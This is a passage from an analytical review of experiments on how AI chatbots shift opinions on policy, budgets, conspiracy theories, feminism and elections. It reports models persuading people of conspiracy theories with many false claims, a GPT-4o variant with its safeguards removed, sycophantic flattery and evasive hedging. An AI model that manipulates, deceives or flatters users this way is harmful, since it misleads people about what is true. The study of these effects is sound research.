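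That last result means that the neutral instruction did not have a neutral effect. The model may have leaned one way by default, or these laws may sound good when someone explains them. Fisher and colleagues point out that party leaders rarely talk about such subjects, so their supporters have no cue to follow and may judge a policy by whichever aspect they notice. The Lacey Act is a conservation law, but it also punishes criminals, and a conservative might like it for that reason. Whoever explains the law first can make it seem to be mainly about conservation or mainly about crime.

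The study counted forming a first opinion as changing one, although slant may affect the two differently. The first questionnaire offered "I don't know enough to say", which Fisher and colleagues scored as 0, the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing. The second questionnaire dropped that option, so everyone who had chosen it had to pick a side and counted as having changed their opinion, even if they picked at random. This happened in the neutral group too, so it shouldn't create a false difference between chatbots.

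### Dividing a budget

In the second task, participants played a mayor with leftover money to divide among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, heard the chatbot's advice, discussed it and made a final decision. In this task, 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with about 6% in the policy task.

Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points and for welfare by 2.7, and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 and for public safety by 3.0. Republicans who used the liberal one gave schools 5.0 points more and welfare 3.4 more, mostly by cutting public safety by 6.6. These figures are changes from people's first proposals and don't subtract the changes seen with the neutral chatbot. Some of the effects are less certain after that comparison. Democrats' increase for public safety, which GeekWire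 used as its example of the effect, was not significantly larger than with the neutral chatbot. The changes to schools held up in both parties.

People know what schools and police forces are, so the subject was familiar, but they probably had no settled view on what percentage each should get. A person can know a lot about a subject and still be unsure about a particular question within it.

Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label persuasion techniques and framing in the budget conversations. The slanted and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly in their use of techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority, but the conservative chatbot emphasised safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and vulnerable residents. The researchers counted how often each technique and frame appeared but did not test which of them changed participants'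 budgets, so the study does not establish GeekWire's claim that framing had more impact than persuasion techniques.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Fisher and colleagues report that people who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected by the slant, and suggest education as a remedy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their statistical model had the form:

change in opinion = baseline + effect of liberal chatbot + effect of conservative chatbot + effect of AI knowledge

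The last term shifts everyone with more AI knowledge by the same amount in the same direction, whichever chatbot they used. It was significant only for Democrats on conservative policies, where its value of −0.79 meant a more liberal change. That change offsets the slant for someone using the conservative chatbot but adds to it for someone using the liberal one. The model doesn't test whether knowledge weakens the influence of slant, because it doesn't let each chatbot's effect vary with people's AI knowledge.

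The same problem affects the finding that noticing the bias gave no protection. About 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and the researchers again added this awareness as a separate term. Fisher and colleagues warn that neither analysis can establish cause, because they did not randomly assign knowledge or awareness. I think both questions are still open.

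### A subject people already argue about

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose US defence spending, a subject on which many people do have a view. The 336 participants gave their view on a scale from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (raise substantially) before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. Both persuasive chatbots used the language of careful budgeting, and the researchers told them not to name the value they were appealing to.

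Average support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one. It rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that argued for increases, which was significantly different from the other two results. The two declines did not differ significantly from each other, although both slanted chatbots worked according to the paper's summary.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's message became more entrenched in their views, but their own counts provide little support for this.

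- Among conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 of 35 raised their rating. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who used the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.
- Among liberals who heard the case for increases, the paper counts 32 of 62 as backfiring. These people left their ratings unchanged. Only 7 lowered them, or 11%, compared with 13% of liberals who used the neutral chatbot. Meanwhile 23 of the 62 moved towards the chatbot's position.

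Some people may have become more certain without changing their rating, as happened in the older studies of people who resisted a message. One liberal wrote that the discussion had "crystalized my thinking". But Wise and colleagues inferred entrenchment from written explanations. They didn't ask people to rate their certainty before and after the discussion, so it's hard to tell whether someone's belief had become firmer or they had just written a longer answer. They also excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because of connection errors, unfinished surveys or too few messages. If people who disliked what the chatbot told them were more likely to give up, the results would understate resistance.

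### Was it the unfamiliarity?

Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the history experiment probably found an effect because people didn't know the events, and that he would have expected none for the attacks of September 11, 2001. This prediction is reasonable and fits the earlier example of the newcomer and the transport researcher. But Shu and colleagues didn't include a famous event for comparison, and they chose the two events on the assumption that most people knew little about them.

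Comparing the studies gives little support to Karell's argument. In the defence study, the averages for the two opposing chatbots ended up 0.63 points apart, about 9% of the length of the scale. In the history experiment, the liberal and conservative versions ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 8%. Opinions on the familiar subject therefore do not appear to have been harder to shift. However, participants in the defence study talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, while those in the history experiment read two short texts, so it may have taken stronger persuasion to shift opinions on defence by a similar amount.

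Fisher and colleagues came closest to testing whether people who know less about a subject are easier to sway, because they asked participants about their prior knowledge. Depending on the party and the type of policy, between 53% and 75% said they had none. The results were similar when the researchers analysed only these people. Of the five effects that had been significant in the full sample, three became slightly larger and two slightly smaller, all by less than the margin of error. Even if ignorance makes people much easier to sway, removing those who knew something could not have strengthened the effects much, because most of the full sample had no prior knowledge. Fisher and colleagues did not report separate results for the people who did know something.

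One experiment therefore assumed that participants were unfamiliar with the subject and the other measured how unfamiliar they were, but neither varied it. Researchers could vary it by giving a random half of the participants a balanced briefing on the Seattle strike a few days before everyone reads a slanted summary. If framing works because people lack knowledge, the summary should shift opinions more among those who had no briefing. It would also help to ask both groups beforehand what they think of strikes and how sure they are, since a briefing might make people more certain of their opinion without changing it.

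## Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

Researchers can ask people to name something they are unsure about, rather than assume that a subject will be unfamiliar. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, did this with conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Each of 3,996 US adults picked a theory and discussed it with an AI, which the researchers randomly instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false.

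To qualify, people had to show in two ways that they were uncertain. First they described the theory and gave their reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it, and a language model judged whether they were ambivalent. Anyone who came across as a firm believer or a firm sceptic got one more try. They then rated the theory on a slider from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 marked "uncertain". Only those who answered above 25 and below 75 went on to the conversation.

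This is a stricter test than the one Wu and colleagues used, which measured only distance from the midpoint. It also probably selected mostly people who were torn rather than uninformed, because someone who had never thought about the Kennedy assassination would find it hard to give reasons on both sides. The researchers didn't ask how sure people were of their ratings, which could matter because Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker had found that people with mixed attitudes were easier to persuade when they were more certain of those attitudes.

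The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments. The fourth divided people among four of the most advanced models available at the time. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

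### Belief moved both ways

The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point slider. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly would not argue for the theories, and the experiment on accuracy.

| Model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
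| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The models could talk unsure people into a conspiracy theory about as easily as out of it. For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. Claude moved people further towards the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the opposite. One participant's rating of the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation.

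No group rated a theory twice without a persuasive conversation in between, so the comparison between the two directions is less certain than it looks. If ratings would have drifted down by 2 points anyway, the first model's true effects would be a rise of 15.7 points and a fall of 10.1, rather than 13.7 and 12.1. The gap between the two groups would still be 25.8 points, because drift affects both equally. The experiments therefore show that the side the AI argued made a large difference, but the two effects are nearly equal only if there was little drift. There probably was little, since in an earlier study of believers, the ratings of people who chatted about something else fell by only 1% to 3%.

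It is also only roughly true that one group heard the truth and the other heard falsehoods. Some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is much harder to rule out than a faked moon landing. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported claims, and acknowledge that not all conspiracy theories are false.

In the first experiment, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, a difference the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. Part of the difference could come from the scale, though, because a rating above 60 can't rise by 40 points and a rating below 40 can't fall by 40. The average first rating was about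 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11.5. If the ratings were roughly normal, a third of participants had no room for a 40-point rise, while only a tenth had no room for a 40-point fall. Among people who did have room, the shares would be about 18% for the case against and 12% for the case in favour, so the gap would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

Participants also preferred the AI that argued for the conspiracy. In the first experiment they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more information that was new to them (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10). They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whose AI argued against the conspiracy. They considered the two equally unbiased. (In one sentence on the pooled experiments,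 the paper reports better ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, but this contradicts its discussion and is probably a slip.) Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was challenging their judgement. If so, even people close to the midpoint can feel that an assistant is for or against them.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, even though private belief in the theory rose by 20 points.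 Perhaps people worry that repeating something doubtful will hurt their reputation.

Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues pooled the experiments and compared the beliefs of similar people after the AI had argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The gap was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable. People who trusted AI more shifted further in either direction, while frequent AI users shifted less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

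### Do unsure people move more than convinced ones?

These experiments excluded everyone who was convinced, so they can't show how uncertain people compare with believers. The best available comparison is earlier work on believers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher talk with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The model argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers followed up two months later.

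Unsure participants' belief fell by 12 or 13 points with GPT-4o in the 2026 experiments, so they don't seem to have been easier to talk out of a theory than the believers in the 2024 study. However, the two studies used different models and participants. The closest match is a smaller test in the 2024 study, which recruited believers through Lucid, the same marketplace for survey participants that the 2026 experiments used. Belief in that test fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is almost the same result as for the unsure.

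In the 2024 study, people's first belief rating had a curved relation to how far their belief fell, but it explained only about 0.2% of the variation. The theory's importance to a person's view of the world mattered more consistently. People who considered the theory more important changed their belief less, though belief still fell by 5.8 points among those at the top of the importance scale. Extremity and importance can both make an attitude strong, but they affected persuasion differently.

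Results were similar for newer theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments recruited 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial views of these events. An AI that argued against those views lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and lowered it more than a list of known facts did. In the Trump experiment, the effect did not vary significantly with initial belief. In the Kirk experiment, each additional 10 points of initial belief was associated with a further drop of about 1.6 points, so belief would have dropped about 6 points more for someone who started at 90 than for someone who started at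 50.

None of this evidence suggests that people near the midpoint move more when an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. That fits the findings of Kovach and colleagues, whose participants moved further the more strongly the AI contradicted them. The evidence doesn't settle whether the same holds when an AI argues *for* a theory, because a believer at 90 can rise only 10 points and these studies did not try to persuade firm sceptics.

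### Accuracy, corrections and refusals

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. This made it less persuasive when arguing for the theories, but not when arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it did not do so. Often it began by presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory as instructed, and belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% as much as with the standard instructions.

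Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to follow the instruction, but by their figures this accounts for only about half of it. There was a rise of 7.6 points in the 85% of conversations where the model complied and a fall of 14.4 in the other 15%. This averages out to a rise of about 4.3 points, 7.6 less than the standard model's 11.9. The conversations where the model didn't comply account for about 3.9 points of that difference (15% of the drop from 11.9 to −14.4), and weaker persuasion in the rest accounts for about 3.7 (85% of the drop from 11.9 to 7.6). Weaker persuasion may matter somewhat more than this suggests, since the model probably complied more often when a theory had more true facts in its favour. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment separately and call its results exploratory.

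A rise of 7.6 points is still considerable for a model limited to accurate claims. In all three experiments that used GPT-4o, most of what it told people in support of the theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In the fourth experiment, 41% of the claims Claude made for the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that false claims add nothing. But an AI can evidently mislead people through its choice of true statements, as the slanted histories of the Seattle strike did, and checking each sentence would not reveal the problem.

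Corrections worked well, at least straight away. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy, participants read that it might have used false information. They then talked with a second AI, which could see the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending below its starting level both times. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also got a correction, but their new doubts remained, so a correction does not simply cancel whatever came before it.

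However, this correction came minutes after the persuasion, participants knew that an AI had probably misled them, and the second AI had precise information about what to rebut. Someone who picks up a slanted view from an assistant at home usually has none of these advantages. The experiments also didn't test whether the original belief returns after a few weeks.

With no special instruction beyond being told to argue for a conspiracy, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in about 16%. Belief in this group fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the claims the model made in support of the theories were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but the usual safeguards at the time didn't ensure it.

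A model that argues against what it was told to promote still changes uncertain people's opinions, and whether this helps them depends on whether the model is right. A few conspiracies were real, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. In the 2024 study, about 1% of participants named a true one. Their belief did not fall, which is encouraging, but there were far too few of them to show how reliably a model can tell true conspiracies from false ones. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations in that study as true.

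### Why warnings helped in some experiments and not others

The companies that make the models decide on accuracy rules and refusals, but a school, website or survey can warn users directly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

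In the first of two experiments, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial opinion, but if their rating was between 40 and 60, the researchers chose the AI's side at random. That rule makes the total change hard to interpret, since ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but it doesn't affect the comparison between people who saw the warning and people who didn't.

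The warning reduced the change in opinion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, which reduced the change by 3.5 points, hardly more than the general warning. Combining all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

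"About half" may be too precise. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points. Those figures would suggest a reduction of only a quarter, but they weight the topics differently, so dividing one by the other isn't strictly valid, and the 8.4 is very uncertain. The evidence that warnings help looks good, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on how the results are averaged. The estimates also combine all participants, so they don't show whether a warning protects undecided people as well as those with firm opinions.

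A warning can also make people resist information that would have corrected a mistake. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, though Orchinik and Rand did not. Their 2,144 participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This warning reduced the correction by 23%, and a stronger version, with details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced it by 28%. Both versions reduced persuasion more than an even-handed notice that AI can be biased. People who read the stronger version wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so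 they hadn't just stopped paying attention.

Warnings did not stop an AI writing assistant from shifting people's opinions in a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list beforehand had a weaker effect.

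The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. They may have been an unusual group, since they chose to refuse, but the finding suggests that seeing the phrases can be enough to shift opinions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the middle of the scale was marked "not sure", so the study can't show whether the suggestions influenced people with no view more than those with a firm moderate one.

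In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some read a warning about the AI's bias before writing, and others learned of it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion.

The wording of the warnings may have mattered. Science News compares the Cornell warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. People watching for false statements may relax when each suggestion turns out to be a reasonable argument. Orchinik and Rand told people to expect one-sidedness, which better described what they were about to see. However, Naaman says the Cornell participants were also told that the AI was biased, so wording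 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The task seems a more likely reason. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI usually contradicted the participant, who could see its position and answer back. DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts suggest that a warning can make people answer back more. An autocomplete tool gives users nothing to argue with because it suggests phrases in the middle of their own sentences, and about three-quarters of the people who used the Cornell tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. A warning can make writers check those ideas more carefully, but it can't show them the ideas the assistant left out.

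Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. The second Cornell experiment divided about 1,100 people among several groups and four topics. If its warning had reduced the shift by a quarter, about the effect DiGiuseppe and Robison found, an experiment of that size could easily have missed it.

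## Spoken conversations with people who agreed, disagreed or stood in the middle

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers excluded people with firm views and told the AI to persuade the rest. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, instead recruited people with all kinds of opinions on a familiar subject, feminism, and never told the AI to change anyone's mind. Their 616 participants, all in the UK, rated how far feminism had gone on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

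After that, 452 of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three versions. They instructed one version to support the position that feminism had not gone far enough and another to support the position that it had gone too far. Both were told to maintain their stance "if tenable". The third was given only the topic, so any slant came from the model's default lean. The other 164 participants, the control group, recorded a short statement of their own views without talking to an AI. Everyone then answered the question again.

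### Which way people moved

Low numbers mean "not far enough", so a negative change is a move in the feminist direction, whatever side the AI took. These are the effects on someone who started at the midpoint, compared with the control group:

- AI supporting "not far enough": −0.96
- AI supporting "too far": +0.38
- AI with no assigned side: −0.37

Both of the AIs with a side moved people towards it (a positive belief shift), but one shift was two and a half times as large as the other. The AI with no side moved people in the feminist direction about as far as the "too far" version moved them the other way. This default lean, which nobody had asked for, was small, equivalent to about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

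The control group also moved, by an average of 0.22 points in the feminist direction. Frantzi and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps people who have just recorded their views for a researcher tend to choose the answer they think sounds better. Without a control group, the default lean would have looked about half again as large (−0.54), and the effect of the "too far" version would have looked half as large (+0.18). Frantzi and colleagues also point out that people with anti-feminist views may have felt freer to express them after talking with an AI that shared them. In that case, some of the +0.38 would reflect candour rather than persuasion.

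About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis. Most of them never talked to the AI, so they can't have left because they disliked what it said.

### People who started out opposed

Frantzi and colleagues' statistical model lets the effect of each conversation depend on the person's first answer. They subtracted 5 from that answer, so the result, x, runs from −5 to 5 and is 0 at the midpoint. (The published averages confirm this, since putting each group's average first answer into the model gives its average second answer to within about 0.01.) The effects compared with the control group are:

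"not far enough" AI = −0.96 − 0.25x

AI with no side = −0.37 − 0.12x

"too far" AI = 0.38 − 0.06x

The table shows what these formulas predict for people at the centre and at each end.

| First answer | "Not far enough" AI | AI with no side | "Too far" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not far enough) | +0.29 | +0.23 | +0.68 |
| 5 (midpoint) | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| 10 (too far) | −2.21 | −0.97 | +0.08 |

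Someone who started at 10, and so was sure to disagree with the "not far enough" AI, would move more than twice as far as someone who started at the midpoint. The pattern was similar but weaker with the AI that took no side. With the "too far" AI, opponents again appeared to move more (an estimated 0.68 points, against 0.08 for supporters), but the difference could be due to chance.

The two positive numbers at the top left come from fitting a straight line to a scale that has ends. They don't show that people who fully agreed with the AI moved away from it. The model predicts that someone in the control group who started at 0 would end at −0.31, which isn't a possible answer. It predicts that people who started at 0 would hardly move after talking with either AI, so they seem to have risen compared with the control group. The figures for the ends of the scale also have a margin of error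 of roughly half a point, much larger than for the middle.

The limited room at the ends of the scale could also make opponents seem easier to persuade than they are. Frantzi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without people who had started below 2 or above 8, and the results held. When they also tried a method designed for scales with a fixed minimum and maximum, the extra movement of opponents was no longer statistically significant for the AI with no side. The evidence that opponents moved more is therefore good for the "not far enough" AI but weaker for the AI with no side.

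Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the pattern, because people in the control group who started far apart stayed, on average, just as far apart.

### A default lean in conversation

After talking to the AI with no side, two people who started at 2 and 8 would end up about 0.7 points closer together than two similar people in the control group. This is the pattern expected of a default lean, whereas sycophancy would have moved them further apart.

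This evidence covers only one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and one topic. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six models from different companies on 65 policy proposals, including ranked-choice voting, tax reform and rules for chatbots. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions before and after a conversation with an AI. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The researchers told participants to treat the AI as a discussion partner and didn't instruct the AI to persuade them.

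About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, and none of the differences between them were statistically significant. However, only about 43 people discussed each of the twelve topics with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with those in earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI, but not in the control group. This suggests that a default lean can sometimes move people in the direction they would go if they learned more about a subject. It doesn't show that they changed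 their minds for good reasons, and Hewitt and colleagues say that deliberation and conversation with AI may work quite differently.

Deliberation had reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, but talking with an AI left it almost unchanged. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group.

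That second result is compatible with convergence. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, people from opposite ends of the scale moved closer together on average after talking with the AI with no side, yet the spread of opinions in that group also grew (the standard deviation rose from 2.74 to 2.88). People who had started with the same opinion ended up with different ones, which added more spread than the convergence removed. The unchanged gap between parties is stronger evidence against convergence, but party is only a rough guide to someone's initial opinion of a proposal about chatbots.

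### Why one side was more persuasive

Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two sides, so a difference between the audiences can't explain why the "not far enough" AI had a larger effect. To look for an explanation, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the transcripts. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-4o behaved in each way.

| Behaviour | "Not far enough" AI | AI with no side | "Too far" AI |
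|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced new facts or examples | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Hedged | 66% | 56% | 89% |
| Changed the subject to avoid a point | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| Engaged with the user's initial reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |

When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and dodged more. It engaged with the reasons of 92% of users who shared its assigned view, but only 24% of those who opposed it. With the opposite assignment, the figures were 95% and 83%. The "too far" AI's failure to engage with most opponents may be why they didn't clearly shift their opinions more than its supporters did, even though they had the most room to shift.

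Frantzi and colleagues believe that GPT-4o argues better for positions close to its default lean. That would fit the results, and so would Shu and colleagues' suggestion that a conservative prompt worked against the same model's lean in their history experiment. But Frantzi's team didn't vary hedging or engagement, so they can't tell how much either contributed. They also mention that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. The words "if tenable" also allowed the model to retreat from a position it couldn't defend well.

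Evidence alone doesn't explain the size of the effects. The AI with no side introduced new facts less often than the "too far" AI, yet it moved people about as far in the other direction. However, the classification recorded only whether a conversation contained any new fact, not how many, and Hackenburg and colleagues had found that the number matters.

Gemini's ratings were also less reliable for evidence than for most other behaviours. Gemini and a human researcher agreed on 84% of 19 test conversations, but nearly all of these conversations contained evidence, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. Random mistakes would mostly hide differences between the versions, but Gemini could also have judged one side's arguments more strictly.

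### Flattery that people liked

Gemini classified GPT-4o as sycophantic in 98% of conversations where it had no side to argue, and in about 87% where it had one, whichever side it was. A conversation counted as sycophantic if it showed at least two listed signs, such as five or more instances of strong praise, or objections that the AI softened or dropped when the user resisted. The definition concerns the AI's manner, so an AI could praise a user's insight throughout the conversation while arguing for the opposite view and still count as sycophantic.

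On scales from 0 to 10, people in these conversations rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs than people in the other conversations did. They also rated their feelings afterwards 1.9 points more positive and the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive. But Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change.

This finding depends on few conversations. Judging by the published percentages, only about 40 of the 452 were not sycophantic, including three with the AI that had no side. The estimated effect of sycophancy on people's second answer was −0.05, with a margin of error of about half a point. That margin is larger than the whole effect of the default lean.

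If sycophancy entrenches people, the average effect should still be near zero, because movements in opposite directions would cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether people in sycophantic conversations moved further towards the side they had started on, which is a better test of entrenchment. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, but not statistically significant. Its margin of error allows for at most a small amount of entrenchment, about 0.15 points for someone who started at 8.

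However, the researchers observed GPT-4o's sycophancy but did not control it. GPT-4o may have flattered some kinds of users more than others, and those users may have differed in how easily they changed their minds. For instance, people who argued hard might have gotten more direct answers and also been harder to persuade. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the same person talked with a less flattering AI. They also provide little evidence about the effect of agreement itself, since an AI that praises someone and then disagrees may affect them differently from one that praises them and agrees.

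The ratings do show that people are poor judges of whether they have been persuaded. Participants found all three versions about equally persuasive, although one had moved people much further than the others. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' participants said the AI had influenced them less when they thought it disagreed with them, but their ratings moved furthest towards it in those cases.

### Voters and the candidate they opposed

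Opponents also moved more in election experiments published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The AI had instructions to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

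Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, on a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. People who already supported the AI's candidate became only slightly more supportive. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points.

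Some of the difference between supporters and opponents could again come from the limits of the scale. The two groups also had different conversations. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* explains that the AI tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely to. An AI urging someone to vote may spend less time on the candidate's merits.

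The pro-Harris AI had a larger effect than the pro-Trump AI. This resembles the imbalance in the feminism study but is harder to interpret, because the people who disagreed with the pro-Harris AI were Trump voters and those who disagreed with the pro-Trump AI were Harris voters. Either the arguments or the audiences could explain the difference. Fact-checks did find that AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

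Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans, and opposition can't explain the difference because the comparison is between opponents in each country. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that American voters already knew the candidates very well, and that the more people have already heard, the less they respond to new evidence. That fits the earlier example of the transport researcher. But the countries differ in many other ways, and voters weren't randomly assigned to long or short campaigns, so the comparison can't establish that familiarity caused the difference.

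Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that persuasive AIs could tip elections in which people haven't yet made up their minds. The larger effects in Canada and Poland came from people who already preferred one candidate, so they are only indirect evidence about undecided voters. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist quoted in the article, says the AI makes people feel warmer towards the candidate they oppose without changing their view of their own candidate. Few participants shifted enough to change their planned vote.

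### Why opposition and certainty work in different directions

Wu and colleagues found that people with weak beliefs changed their opinions more, while in these experiments the people who changed most were often those furthest from the AI's position. These findings can both be true under Gerber and Green's formula, which multiplies the gap between a person's opinion and the position they encounter by a weight that shrinks as the person becomes more certain.

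Suppose four voters hear an assistant make a case for free buses that would justify a rating of 80. The weights in this example are invented.

| Voter | First rating | Weight | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed and unsure | 20 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Opposed and sure | 20 | 0.1 | 6 |
| In the middle and unsure | 50 | 0.4 | 12 |
| In the middle and sure | 50 | 0.1 | 3 |

A study that compares a sure opponent with an unsure person in the middle will find that weaker beliefs move more, but if both people are unsure, it will find that opponents move more. People with extreme opinions are often surer of them, so the result depends on how closely extremity and certainty are correlated on the subject.

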